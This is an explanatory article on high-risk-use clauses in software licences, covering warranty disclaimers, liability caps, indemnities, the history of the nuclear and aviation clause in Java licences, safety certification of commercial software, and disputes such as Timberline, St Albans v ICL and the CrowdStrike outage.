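# Liability disclaimers for high-risk uses and responsibility for AI deployment

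## What a high-risk-use clause says and whom it binds

A high-risk-use clause is a contract term in which a company declares that it has not designed, licensed or warranted its product for uses where failure could cause death, injury or severe damage. Software companies have put such terms in their licences for decades, usually citing nuclear plants, aircraft and life support as examples, and companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) now use similar ones. The company that makes and supplies the software is the vendor, and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or an airline, is the deployer. Both have agreed to the clause, sometimes only by clicking to accept it, but a patient or passenger whom the software harms, the third-party victim, usually has not. Whether vendors can hand responsibility for safety to deployers by contract depends in large part on how far the clause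 can affect that victim.

### A clause taken apart

In August 2009 the Californian company Meru Networks licensed wireless software and circuit-board designs from the chip maker Atheros. Under Section 9.2 of Atheros Communications' *Atheros Technology License Agreement* (2009), headed "High Risk Applications", Atheros refuses to warrant its technology for products that need "fail-safe performance", such as nuclear facilities, aircraft navigation, air traffic control, life support machines, surgical implants and weapons. The clause also covers any other system whose failure "could lead directly to death, personal injury, or severe physical or environmental damage". This general category matters more than the examples because it includes products they omit, such as railway signals. The word "directly" leaves room for argument, since software often contributes to an injury through several people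 and machines.

Under the rest of the section, Meru assumes "all risk of such uses". If Meru or its customers "at any tier" put the technology to such a use, Meru must defend Atheros against the resulting claims and pay them. This duty covers uses by buyers of Meru's equipment whom Meru may never have dealt with.

Most vendors begin with a fuller statement about design than Atheros, whose statement covers only the use of its software with other companies' chips. *High Risk Activities*, a page on the contract-wording website Law Insider, reproduces a stock sentence that a number of software firms have used with small changes. According to this sentence, the product is "not fault-tolerant", meaning that it may stop working when one of its parts fails, and the vendor did not design or intend it as "on-line control equipment in hazardous environments". The vendor can later use the sentence as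 evidence, even though it makes no promise and forbids no use. A buyer who claims that the vendor sold the product for reactor control has to explain why they accepted a document containing it.

Meru's contract does not ban high-risk use, so Meru could build the chips into a heart monitor and bear the risk. A licence of Aruba Networks, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of High Risk Applications Clause in Contracts*, contains nearly the same paragraph but adds that Aruba "may not use or permit any third party to use" the software or equipment for a high-risk activity. If Aruba used them in a heart monitor, it would break its contract and also owe the indemnity.

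### Four devices

Lawyers distinguish four devices in terms of this kind, and vendors combine them freely.

A valid warranty disclaimer removes one of a deployer's grounds for suing the vendor, namely that the product broke a promise of fitness. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that the states enact with local changes, adds certain promises to a sale of goods even if the seller never made them. One is that the goods are "merchantable", meaning roughly that they are fit for their ordinary purposes. *Will It Travel Downstream* (McWilliams and Smith, 2022) explains that a seller can cancel this promise with a conspicuous written disclaimer. Article 2 of the UCC covers goods and not services, so a court may first have to decide which of the two software is.

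A liability cap limits how much a claimant can recover but does not remove the grounds for suing. Atheros caps its total liability to Meru at the fees Meru has paid, whether Meru sues in contract, in negligence or under a statute. It also excludes liability for lost profits and other indirect losses. The cap protects only Atheros, and Meru's duty to indemnify is uncapped.

An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from specified claims. Here, the deployer not only gives up its own claims against the vendor but also agrees to pay for other people's. Microsoft's *For Online Services*, the general terms for its cloud products, contains an unusually broad indemnity. The customer must cover all damages, costs and legal fees from claims over high-risk use, including claims that Microsoft "was negligent in designing or providing" the service, and limits on liability elsewhere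 in the contract do not apply. Microsoft probably mentions negligence explicitly because courts are often reluctant to read an indemnity as covering the protected party's own carelessness unless the wording is plain.

The use restriction governs the customer's conduct. Under Google's *Acceptable Use Policy*, the customer agrees not to use the services for activities such as air traffic control or life support. A clause from the software company AVEVA, which Law Insider has found in nine contracts, forbids high-risk use unless AVEVA consents in writing and "is consulted regarding the specific deployment, system set-up and Software support plan". Unlike Google's policy, this clause gives the customer a way to proceed by involving the people who know the software.

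Some vendors go further and assign engineering work. Microsoft requires its cloud customers to design every application so that, if the service fails, safety does not fall below a level that is "reasonable, appropriate, and legal". Oracle makes users who choose dangerous applications responsible for fail-safe measures, backup and redundancy. Under such terms, the deployer must assume that the product will fail and design for that failure. This can prompt real care, meaning costly effort that makes harm less likely, if the deployer reads the terms and has engineers who can act on them. A warranty disclaimer or liability cap gives the deployer a financial reason to be careful but no instructions on how to prevent harm.

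### Three relationships

The vendor and the deployer have a contract with each other. The victim often has no contract with the deployer about the software, so the victim sues the deployer under a statute or in negligence, which requires showing that the deployer failed to take reasonable care. The victim can also sue the vendor in negligence or in product liability, under which a maker may owe compensation for a defective product even if the maker was careful.

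A clause can settle the first of these relationships but not the last, because a contract can waive only the rights of its parties. Meru could give up its own claims against Atheros but not anyone else's. Vendors do try to notify people beyond the customer. An undated software *License Agreement*, for example, requires the customer to ensure that licensees and end users receive a copy of the high-risk notice. But the end user of air traffic software is a controller, so the passengers get no copy, and receiving one would not amount to agreeing to it.

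American warranty law is a partial exception. Section 2-318 of the UCC lets some people who bought nothing sue on the seller's warranty. The version that the D.C. Council (1963) publishes covers the buyer's family, household and house guests. The New York State Senate's *Third Party Beneficiaries of Warranties Express or Implied* (2014) is wider, covering any natural person the goods could reasonably be expected to affect. However, these people get only the warranty the buyer had. According to the official comment that the D.C. Council prints with the section, disclaimers and limits on remedies in the sale are "equally operative against beneficiaries". The comment adds that the section does not reduce remedies based on negligence.

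The American rule on product liability favours the victim. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the common law that many state courts adopted, made sellers strictly liable for dangerously defective products. The course provider Sophia quotes its comment m, under which no disclaimer "between the seller and his immediate buyer" affects the injured person's claim. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, on products liability, has since replaced section 402A, but section 18 of the new Restatement keeps the principle for new products that harm people. Businesses have more freedom to limit their liability to each other. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Disclaimers* (2016) describes the Kaiser Steel case, in which the California Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a strict liability claim because two companies of roughly equal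 economic strength had agreed to limit the defendant's liability.

The clause can still matter when a victim sues the vendor. The vendor can offer it as evidence that it gave a warning, or that it could not have expected the use that led to the injury. Whether this persuades a court depends on what else the vendor told its customers and knew about them. Because the vendor has to argue about its own conduct, its position is weaker than if the victim had signed a waiver.

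### Where the law overrides the clause

The law sets limits even between vendor and deployer. Section 2-719(3) of the UCC, as given in the New York State Senate's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy*, lets a seller limit or exclude consequential damages (losses that follow from a defect, such as medical bills) "unless the limitation or exclusion is unconscionable" (roughly, so one-sided that a court will not enforce it). If consumer goods have injured someone, a limit on these damages is "prima facie unconscionable", which means the court presumes it is unconscionable unless the seller shows otherwise. There is no such presumption for limits on damages for commercial loss. Most of the products discussed here are business software, so the presumption will seldom apply, although a deployer can still try to prove that a limit is unconscionable.

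In English law, whether a business can disclaim liability for negligence depends on the type of harm. Under section 2(1) of the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977*, a business cannot use any contract term or notice to "exclude or restrict his liability for death or personal injury resulting from negligence", even if the price is fair or the customer is experienced. Section 2(2) allows reasonable exclusions for other loss caused by negligence. Under section 11, the party relying on the term must prove that it is reasonable, given what the parties knew or ought to have known when they made the contract. If the term caps liability at a fixed sum, the court must also consider the resources that party could expect to have and whether it could have bought insurance. The law firm EM Law (2026) advises that specific, well-drafted disclaimers of AI errors are more likely to pass this test than general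 ones.

Section 13 extends the limits to terms that exclude or restrict the duty itself. Otherwise, a business might argue that a phrase such as "not designed for life support" excluded no liability and merely defined its duty so that none arose. For consumer contracts, the equivalent of section 2(1) is now section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, headed *Bar on exclusion or restriction of negligence liability*.

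The 1977 Act has gaps that matter for software. Its definition of negligence excludes stricter duties, so section 2 does not govern product liability without fault. Schedule 1 exempts contracts from section 2 so far as they create or transfer copyright or other intellectual property rights, and a vendor could argue that a licence is partly such a contract. Under section 27, the main controls do not apply where English law governs only because the parties chose it. However, a choice of foreign law does not displace the Act if the vendor imposed that choice wholly or mainly to evade the Act. The wording of section 2(1) does not obviously prevent an indemnity between businesses, since the victim keeps the full claim and the indemnity only determines who ultimately pays.

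Many legal systems also refuse to let a contract excuse gross negligence, which is carelessness so serious that it approaches recklessness. The threshold varies from place to place, and some contracts include the exception themselves. Microsoft's *Online Services Supplemental Terms and Conditions*, an older document, names gross negligence in what appears to be a list of exceptions to the liability limit, next to death or injury caused by either party's negligence. Where a jurisdiction doesn't distinguish gross from ordinary negligence, the term means "recklessness". The exception for gross negligence adds little for bodily injury in England, where ordinary negligence is already enough to defeat the exclusion. It matters more when a business is trying to recover money above a cap.

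### A hospital and its database

Suppose a hospital pays $40,000 for a general-purpose database under a licence that excludes use in life support. The hospital's engineers use the database to store alarm limits that its ventilators read. A faulty update from the vendor corrupts some of the limits, an alarm stays silent, and a patient suffers an injury for which a court would award $3 million.

The parties would first argue about whether the clause covers the hospital's use. A Microsoft clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Using Microsoft Software Clause in Contracts* excludes life support systems but permits the storage of configuration data and other non-control uses "the failure of which would not result in death, personal injury" or severe damage. Alarm limits are configuration data, but losing them can injure someone, so that wording probably forbids the hospital's use. The exclusion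 would not apply if the hospital had stored only appointments.

The patient can sue the hospital for negligence in relying on an unsuitable database with no independent alarm. The licence gives the hospital no defence and may well hurt its case, since the patient's lawyers can show that the vendor had warned the hospital in writing.

The patient can also sue the vendor for negligence in preparing the update or, if the court accepts that software is a product, for a defect. The vendor will reply that it warned against this use and that the hospital's decision caused the harm. That defence might succeed on the facts, but the patient has not waived any rights. The disclaimer would apply directly only to a warranty claim, which the patient could not bring under the District of Columbia's version of section 2-318 because the patient is neither a member of the buyer's household nor a guest in the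 buyer's home.

The clause matters most when the hospital has paid the patient and tries to recover from others who share the liability. The disclaimer removes the hospital's warranty claim, and a cap at fees paid would limit any other claim to $40,000. The presumption in section 2-719(3) does not help the hospital, because the database is not consumer goods. An English hospital could challenge the cap as unreasonable, and the vendor would have to show that it is reasonable. In many places, proof of gross negligence would remove the cap.

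If the patient wins a claim against the vendor instead, the amount the vendor can recover from the hospital depends on which clauses the licence contains. With only a disclaimer and a cap, the vendor pays the $3 million and can at most ask the hospital for a share under the general law. With a use restriction, it can sue the hospital for breach but must prove that the breach caused its loss. An indemnity worded like Microsoft's would oblige the hospital to repay the whole award and the vendor's legal costs, even if the court had found the vendor careless. But if the hospital and its insurer can pay only $1 million, the vendor still owes the patient the full award and bears the other $2 million itself.

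## The nuclear and aviation clause in software licences

### Chips, then Java

American chip makers refused life-critical uses of their products well before the nuclear and aviation clause reached the licences for Java, the programming language Sun Microsystems released in 1995. The "Life Support Policy" in National Semiconductor's *NS16000 Data Book* (1983) bars customers from using the company's products as critical components of a life support device without written approval from its president. The notice page of Mitchell and Johnston's *Memory Applications Handbook* (1978), which National also published, has only a general disclaimer of responsibility for the use of its circuits. National therefore probably adopted the policy between 1978 and 1983.

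A component counts as critical if its failure could cause the device to fail or affect its "safety or effectiveness". Those terms come from American medical device law, which Congress had greatly extended in 1976, so the drafters probably had it in mind. The policy covers all of National's products, and the data book describes an operating system as well as chips, so as written the policy already applied to software. A later, undated version, National Semiconductor's *Life Support Policy*, also requires the general counsel's approval.

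Device makers used such chips anyway. *Not intended for use in medical*, a newsgroup post by Florio (1997), records that Robert Leif of the company Ada_Med found a similar exclusion in a January 1997 Intel document on the Pentium processor. In the same message, which Cline quotes more fully, Leif remarked that many medical instruments contained Intel's 486 and Pentium chips. Texas Instruments excluded its MSP430 chip from implants unless "officers of the parties have executed an agreement specifically governing such use". A device maker who wanted such an agreement had to ask whom to contact in a post on the company's support forum, *Class III Medical Device for MSP430 Data Sheet excludes its use*. The same person claimed, without evidence, that over 80% of implants already used the chip.

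Sun Microsystems was using the clause by 11 March 1996, when its *Technology License and Distribution Agreement* (1996) with Microsoft took effect. The agreement let Microsoft build Java into its products. Section 10.2 applies the stock "not fault-tolerant" disclaimer about control equipment to Java, and its examples include nuclear facilities, air traffic control, direct life support machines and weapons systems. Microsoft promises not to "knowingly" use or resell Java for these purposes and to give its customers and end users a copy of the notice. Microsoft disclaims its own version of Java in the same terms, and Sun makes the same promise about Microsoft's version. The agreement provides for an amendment if Sun's standard terms later allow other high-risk activities.

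Sun soon put a similar clause into licences for the public. Sun Microsystems' *Java Internal Noncommercial Use Source License* (1996), dated 1 May, has the same list of dangerous uses but omits the word "knowingly", so a licensee could break the promise without realising it. Sun Microsystems' *Java Developer's Kit Version 1.0.2 Binary Code License* (1996), from September, limits the list to aircraft, air traffic and nuclear facilities. It also omits the general category of systems whose failure could lead directly to death or injury, so it no longer covers devices such as heart monitors.

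For nuclear plants, however, the September clause is wider. It covers the "design, construction, operation or maintenance" of a facility, so it would apply to an engineer who used a Java program to draw pipework in an office. The May clause would not apply, because it concerns control equipment.

Sun Microsystems' *Java Binary Code License* has a 1996 copyright date and no high-risk-use clause. It uses the March agreement's name for Java's programming interface, not the September licence's, which suggests that it dates from the first part of the year. If so, Sun may have let the public download Java without the clause for a time.

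Sun Microsystems' *JDK Version 1.1.x Internal Noncommercial Use Source License* (29 April 1997) repeats the September wording under another heading. In less than a year, Sun had placed the clause under limitation of liability, then restrictions, then disclaimer of warranty. The company does not seem to have decided which of these was the clause's purpose.

### Microsoft's note and Oracle's notice

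Microsoft passed on the required notice with visible reluctance. Its supplemental licence for Windows components reproduces Sun's statement as a "Note on Java Support" and adds that Sun "has contractually obligated Microsoft to make this disclaimer". The licence is undated, but Microsoft probably wrote it between 1996 and 2002, because it mentions the BXA, a US export agency that changed its name in 2002. The note warns users but doesn't forbid any use, and the March agreement required Microsoft to pass on only the warning.

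Other companies altered the clause when they copied it. A version in Law Insider's *Common use of NOTE ON JAVA SUPPORT Clause in Contracts* applies to any product that "contains programs written in Java". The user acknowledges that the whole product, not just its Java parts, is "not designed or licensed" for hazardous control equipment, and warrants not to use it in such equipment. The undated *License Agreement*, which requires customers to pass on its notice, copies Sun's aircraft and nuclear wording but replaces Sun's name with "Licensor".

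Even Sun Microsystems seems to have copied its own text without checking it carefully. In its *Sun BCL J2RE 1.2.x*, a licence for the software that runs Java programs, the clause applies "notwithstanding Section 2", but section 2 is about trademarks. The cross-reference probably came from a document with different numbering.

The note also outlasted the product Microsoft wrote it for. According to Keller's *Microsoft Java Virtual Machine Update*, Microsoft's right to support its version of Java was to last until 31 December 2007. At least one equipment manual still contained the note in March 2011.

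Oracle, which bought Sun in 2010, uses a more general notice. The manual for its hotel and restaurant back-office software, Oracle (2019), states that the product is not intended for "inherently dangerous applications, including applications that may create a risk of personal injury". The same words appear in Oracle (2026), a manual for Argus Safety, which drug companies use to record and report side effects. They also appear under the heading "Hazardous Applications Notice" in the documentation for version 21 of the Java development kit. The notice names no industry and does not require the user to promise to avoid any. A deployer that adds its own safeguards may use the software in dangerous applications, but Oracle disclaims liability for the result.

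PFU's *Use in High-Safety Applications*, a notice for scanning software, combines the old list with this newer approach. It mentions nuclear reactions, automatic flight control and missile firing, and leaves the user to adopt safety measures. Scanning software is unlikely to be used to fire missiles, so readers learn little from the list about the product's risks.

### Software "not licensed" for nuclear plants

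Sun Microsystems also released code under variants of the BSD licence, a short open-source licence that lets people use, change and pass on software. In Sun's *BSD 3-Clause No Nuclear Warranty*, the user acknowledges that the software is "not designed or intended" for designing, building, running or maintaining a nuclear plant. A variant from Oracle uses the wording "not designed, licensed or intended" instead. SPDX, a standard catalogue of software licences, lists the two separately because of this difference.

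The word "licensed" matters because a software licence permits things that copyright would otherwise forbid. If the permission excludes nuclear plants, an engineer who copies the program onto a plant's computer may infringe Oracle's copyright, even if the program works perfectly. Without that word, the engineer has permission, and the sentence is mainly evidence of what Sun was offering. It adds little to the warranty disclaimer, since the licence already excludes all warranties for all uses.

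It is debatable whether Oracle's version withholds permission. The licence permits use and redistribution on three conditions, and the nuclear sentence is not one of them. It comes at the end, as something the user only "acknowledges". In American courts, a user who exceeds the scope of a licence can be liable for infringement, while one who breaks an ordinary promise in it can be liable only for breach of contract. The federal appeals court for the western states applied this distinction to a computer game in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010). A plant operator could argue that Oracle's sentence is neither a limit on scope nor a promise.

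The wording of Sun Microsystems' *Sun No High Risk Activities License*, which covers some sample code, supports that doubt. The licence allows commercial and non-commercial use, then describes the code as not "licensed" for nuclear facilities. Sun may have meant this as an exception to the permission, or may have added the word "licensed" without thinking about copyright.

Free-software projects object to licence clauses that prohibit nuclear or aviation use because their rules do not allow such exceptions. The Debian project's guidelines and the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source both forbid licences from restricting use in a particular field of endeavour. The Free Software Foundation requires that users be free to run a program for any purpose. A project that distributes thousands of programs tells its users that they may use all of them for anything, and one nuclear exception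 would make that untrue. A statement about what the designers intended does not restrict use, so a project can accept it.

The licence for Sun's September 1996 Java kit went further than either open-source text. The licensee warranted that it would not use the kit for aircraft control or nuclear facilities, and the licence ended immediately, without notice, if the licensee broke any provision. A power company that used the kit in a nuclear facility would therefore lose permission to use it for any purpose, including payroll.

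### Why vendors wrote the clause

In *This is why I drink*, karkhaz (2017), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, asked what such clauses were for. Other readers suggested several reasons, but none cited a vendor document. The licences themselves provide a partial test of these suggestions.

Fear of lawsuits is the best-supported explanation for the clause. In the 1996 agreement, the high-risk-use clause belongs to a section whose stated purpose is to "allocate the risks" between Sun and Microsoft. The section before it expressly covers product liability claims by third parties. Microsoft must defend and indemnify Sun, without limit, against such claims over Microsoft's products. Sun's narrower indemnity covers claims over its own reworkings of Microsoft's version of Java and is capped at $17.5 million, equal to five years' licence fees. The two companies had clearly thought about who would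 pay if a product injured someone.

American nuclear law complicates this explanation. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires plant operators to carry financial protection that also covers suppliers if members of the public sue them after an accident. It does not cover damage to the plant itself, so an operator might sue a software vendor over that loss. The clause would be most useful to the vendor in that case, because the operator has agreed to the licence. One LWN reader's explanation was that vendors copy their lists from the exclusions in their insurance policies. That is plausible, but the reader also doubted that anyone updates a licence when the policy changes.

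Some people attribute the Java clause to garbage collection, in which Java automatically reclaims memory that a program no longer needs. Early versions of Java could pause a program to do this, which would be dangerous if the program had to move an aircraft's control surface within a few thousandths of a second. As karkhaz noted, this explanation is speculation. It fits Sun's references to "on-line control", but none of Sun's 1996 and 1997 licences mentions memory or timing. It also cannot explain why Sun excluded the design of nuclear facilities, where a short pause does no harm, or why National had excluded its chips from life support in 1983.

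Other readers suggested export control as the reason for the clause. This explains Apple's iTunes licence, the example that prompted the discussion, which forbids uses prohibited by United States law, including the development of nuclear weapons. It explains Java's licences less well, because Sun deals with exports in a separate section and the nuclear clause applies equally to a power station within the United States. Microsoft's supplemental licence likewise has one paragraph on the failure of Java in dangerous equipment and another on exports to weapons developers.

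One piece of circumstantial evidence links the clause to export control. US export regulations restrict supplies for certain nuclear activities abroad, and their list of those activities includes "design", "construction", "operation" and "maintenance". Sun's September 1996 clause uses the same four words. Sun's lawyers may have borrowed them from the regulations, even if they used them for a different purpose.

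Companies may keep the clause for reasons other than the original ones. Another LWN reader suggested that a company finds it easier to use one set of terms everywhere than to decide which products need which restrictions. Oracle's identical notices for restaurant and drug-safety software are consistent with that, as is Sun's stray reference to its trademark section.

### How excluded software enters safety systems

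#### Nuclear plants

A nuclear plant in the United States can use a commercial product in a safety system if the plant operator, a specialist company or the manufacturer first carries out commercial-grade dedication under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) rules in 10 CFR Part 21. Dedication is a process for showing that an ordinary product will perform its safety function as reliably as one made under a nuclear quality programme.

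The organisation begins with the safety function, such as closing a valve when pressure rises too high. It identifies the properties on which that function depends, called critical characteristics, and decides what result would be acceptable for each. It then inspects, tests or analyses the delivered product. If that is not enough, it can survey the vendor's quality controls, watch the vendor's work at agreed stages or examine the product's past performance. It must keep records that the NRC can audit. It must also evaluate and report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, a duty from which Part 21 exempts suppliers of commercial-grade items.

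Software makes this difficult because a program can pass extensive testing and still fail on an untested combination of inputs. Guidance from the Electric Power Research Institute, which the NRC accepted in 1997, therefore treats dependability as a critical characteristic alongside physical properties and performance. The dedicating organisation verifies it by examining how the vendor designed and tested the product, controlled changes and handled errors. Part 21 does not require an ordinary software vendor to give access to its files. If the vendor refuses and nobody can verify a critical characteristic in another way, the product cannot qualify.

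Dedication also doesn't make a use permissible under the licence. An operator that dedicated Sun's September 1996 kit could have met the NRC's requirements and still broken its promise to Sun. Oracle's general notice doesn't create this conflict because it allows dangerous uses if the deployer adds safeguards.

#### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds the manufacturer of a medical device responsible for the safety of the whole device, including any component from a vendor that has disclaimed medical use. Its guidance on off-the-shelf software, first issued in 1999 and most recently revised in 2023, covers generally available software whose development the manufacturer does not fully control. The guidance is not binding, but it describes the evidence the FDA expects from a manufacturer applying to sell a device.

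The device maker identifies the exact version of the software, explains why it suits the device and specifies the hardware it will run on. The maker describes what the software does in the device and what could happen if it failed, tests it for that purpose and reviews the vendor's list of known faults. The maker must also control later versions, so that a routine update does not change a tested device unnoticed. If failure could injure a patient, the maker looks for ways to reduce the risk, such as an independent alarm.

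Where a software failure could cause death or serious injury, the FDA expects the device maker to show that the vendor's development methods were adequate, which may require an audit, and to have a plan for maintaining the software if the vendor stops supporting it. Under the guidance as first issued, software that still posed a major risk after the maker's safeguards might be unsuitable if no audit was possible. A standard click-through licence usually gives the device maker no right to an audit, so the maker has to negotiate one, choose another product or design the device so that the software cannot cause serious harm.

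#### Aircraft

Avionics rules depend most heavily on records of how the software was made. *Medical Device Lawsuits* explains that DO-178C, a standard that aviation regulators accept as a way of showing that airborne software is safe enough, has five levels based on how critical the code is. The company seeking approval for an aircraft or equipment first works out how serious a failure would be. Level A applies where failure could be catastrophic, and level E where it would have no effect on safety.

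An applicant that wants to reuse existing software, which the standard calls previously developed software, says so in its certification plan. It checks whether the software, the aircraft installation or the development tools have changed since the earlier use. It then compares the existing records with those required at the new level, including requirements, design, source code, tests and the links between them, and fills any gaps. At level A, for example, tests must show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. Applicants normally show this with the source code, so the task is very hard when a vendor supplies only the finished program.

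The standard lets an applicant partly make up for missing records by reconstructing them through reverse engineering, or by citing the software's service history if it has run long enough, in similar conditions, with reliable error reporting. Sun's 1996 kit was poorly suited to reverse engineering because its licence forbade it. Sun did offer source code under a separate licence, but only for internal evaluation, research and education, and that licence also excluded aircraft navigation.

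Some vendors built products to meet these rules. Green Hills Software sells INTEGRITY-178, Wind River sells VxWorks 653 and Lynx sells LynxOS-178. All three are operating systems for avionics, and their vendors can supply evidence for certification. QNX offers an operating system that an outside body has certified to functional safety standards, for uses such as cars and industrial equipment. The US Federal Aviation Administration also lets applicants reuse some of the evidence it has accepted for a software component in an earlier project. The vendor can therefore do part of the work once, so that each deployer doesn't have to try to reconstruct it from outside. The applicant still has to show that the component is safe in its own aircraft.

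### What a court might make of it

Certification does not determine who pays after an accident, and it is uncertain how a court would treat a high-risk-use clause in a software licence. Two decisions of the federal appeals court for the western states are relevant to a victim's claim, although neither was decided on such a clause. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the court upheld a verdict against Jeppesen, a publisher of aviation charts, over a chart based on a faulty government landing procedure. It treated the chart as a product, so Jeppesen could be strictly liable. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one.

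A passenger suing over software whose licence excluded aircraft use could cite these decisions to argue that a program is a product. But Jeppesen sold its charts for navigating aircraft, whereas Sun had stated in writing that Java was not for that purpose. Sun could use that statement to blame the aircraft maker for choosing the software.

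## Software failures between businesses: Timberline and CrowdStrike

Courts have ruled more often on the liability caps and disclaimers that accompany a high-risk-use clause than on the clause itself. Many of the disputes are between businesses and concern only money. The customer has agreed to the vendor's terms, and the court must decide whether to enforce them.

### A construction bid

In December 1993 the construction company M.A. Mortenson used Timberline Software's Precision Bid Analysis program to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital. The program compares subcontractors' prices and finds the cheapest combination. On the day of the bid, it displayed the message "Abort: Cannot find alternate" 19 times. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the work and then learned that its bid was about $1.95 million lower than intended.

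After Mortenson sued for breach of warranty, an internal Timberline memo emerged, dated 26 May 1993, almost seven weeks before Mortenson ordered the software. The memo described a bug that appeared only under four conditions and concluded that it did "not appear to be a major problem". Other customers had apparently encountered the same bug, and Timberline had sent some of them a newer version. Timberline's lead programmer later acknowledged that anyone who recreated the four conditions closely enough could reproduce Mortenson's error message.

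Timberline's licence excluded liability for lost profits and other consequential damages, even for negligence, and capped Timberline's liability at the licence fee. The licence was printed in full on every pouch of diskettes and inside the cover of the manuals. Mortenson said it had never seen the text because Timberline's dealer had opened the packages and installed the program, but the dealer remembered finding the packages already open.

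In *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), seven of the nine judges on the Supreme Court of Washington ruled for Timberline without a trial. They accepted for the sake of argument that Mortenson had not seen the licence, but held that it had agreed to the terms by using the software. They considered the deal a "layered" contract, which began with the purchase order and later included the licence. Mortenson had bought licensed software from Timberline for years, and such licences were normal in the industry.

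The judges then considered whether the limit was unconscionable. In a purely commercial deal, the customer has to prove that it was. Mortenson argued that Timberline should have disclosed the bug before the sale. The majority answered that courts must judge a term by the circumstances when the contract was made, so a hidden defect that emerges later cannot make it unconscionable. Timberline also had not buried the term in fine print, and Mortenson was an experienced national contractor.

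The majority's answer about the bug is not entirely convincing. The majority relied on an official comment to the Uniform Commercial Code that describes such exclusions as dividing "unknown or undeterminable risks" between the parties. Timberline knew about this bug before the sale, although the memo suggests it did not know the bug could cost a customer millions. The court also never considered whether selling the program with a known bug was negligent. Mortenson tried to add negligence and similar claims only after it had lost in the trial court, and the lower courts refused to allow them.

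Two dissenting judges thought the contract was complete when the dealer signed Mortenson's purchase order, so the licence in the box was only a proposal to change it. They would have sent the case back for a court to decide whether Mortenson had accepted the change. Under that approach, a vendor that wanted its cap to apply would have to raise it before agreeing to the sale. The trial judge, who had ruled for Timberline, remarked that he might have decided differently in 1985, before such licences became so familiar.

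### A cap that failed

Four years earlier, an English court had refused to enforce a liability cap. St Albans council had bought a system from International Computers Limited (ICL) to administer the community charge, a flat-rate local tax on adults. In December 1989 the software overstated the number of people liable for the tax by 2,966, in a total of about 94,400. The council therefore set the charge too low and paid too much to the county council, because its contribution depended on the same figure. ICL's standard terms capped its liability for such losses at £100,000.

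The trial judge refused to apply the cap and awarded the council £1.3 million. In *St Albans City and District Council v ICL* (1996), the England and Wales Court of Appeal also refused to apply the cap but reduced the damages. The council had made up £484,000 of the shortfall by charging residents more the following year, so it could recover only the interest on that sum. ICL still had to pay the other £685,000, plus interest.

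The main difference from Washington is the legal test. Under section 3 of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that contracts on its own standard terms can limit its liability for breach only so far as the limit is reasonable, and the business must prove that it is. ICL argued that section 3 did not apply because the parties had negotiated. The court held that the council had still contracted on ICL's standard terms, which the negotiations had left effectively untouched.

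White (1997), in *Caveat Vendor?*, lists the trial judge's four reasons for finding the cap unreasonable. The council had less bargaining power, ICL had not justified a cap so small compared with the risk, ICL had £50 million of insurance worldwide, and the judge thought an international computer company could bear the loss better than a local authority. ICL had also pressured the council by warning that any change to the terms would have to go through its lawyers and cause delay, and that it would give the council's reserved hardware to someone else if the council did not sign within a week.

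White thinks the courts were too generous to the council, which had advice from the accountants Coopers & Lybrand, knew about the cap and was partly to blame for its shortage of time. White also complains that the judges never asked whether ICL's policy covered a loss of this kind. The law firm Nabarro Nathanson reviewed product liability policies in the software trade and found none that covered purely financial loss. That is a serious objection to the third reason, though ICL had the burden of proof and was best placed to explain its own insurance.

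Later English decisions have favored vendors more. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's limits on liability against a mail-order seller of computer products. Cohen (2001), in *Limiting liability in IT supply contracts*, read the ruling as a warning to courts not to strike down such clauses too readily. SCL's *The Rebirth of Limited Liability Clauses?* places the St Albans case in the period when courts were most willing to strike them down, a position from which they had already begun to retreat. An experienced company that agrees to a liability cap in England is therefore likely to be bound by it, much as Mortenson was.

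### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Its Falcon software looks for signs of an attack, and part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can stop the whole machine. The update was a small file of detection instructions that called for a 21st piece of data, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Falcon read past the end of the list into memory it was not supposed to use, which crashed Windows.

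Many computers loaded the file again when they restarted and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in less than an hour and a half, but this did not fix machines that could no longer start properly. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time.

CrowdStrike said the file had passed an automatic check despite containing bad data, Gizmodo reported. Delta Air Lines (2024) argues in its complaint against the company that this was no substitute for a test, since loading the file on a single computer would have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike also sent the file to customers all at once, instead of starting with a small share of machines and stopping if they failed. In its own analysis, published that August, the company accepted that it should have released such files in stages.

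Delta had opted out of automatic updates so that it could control changes to its systems, but CrowdStrike's setting applied only to new versions of the Falcon program. CrowdStrike still sent files of detection instructions to every customer, so Delta had no chance to test the file that stopped its computers. After the outage, CrowdStrike let customers control when and where they install these files.

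### What CrowdStrike's terms covered

CrowdStrike's published terms include the standard "not fault-tolerant" sentence and exclude use in aircraft navigation, air traffic control, nuclear facilities and life support. The warranty for Falcon Complete, a version that CrowdStrike's staff manage for the customer, excludes similar uses and makes the customer responsible for safe use on computers "interfacing with" the excluded applications (CrowdStrike, 2021).

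These exclusions probably matter little to Delta's case, even though Delta is an airline. CrowdStrike (2024), the version of the terms available to British public bodies three months before the outage, applies only if the customer has no other valid agreement, and Delta had signed its own with CrowdStrike in 2022. That agreement may contain the same exclusions, but Delta used Windows for servers, staff workstations and the information screens at airport gates, not to steer aircraft, and the harm was cancelled flights.

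The clause fits some other customers better, because the outage also disrupted hospitals and emergency services, and some of their computers may well have supported life-critical work. CrowdStrike could tell these customers that the clause made them responsible for safe use. But like Delta, they could not delay or test the file, so their only remaining precaution was a backup that did not depend on Falcon.

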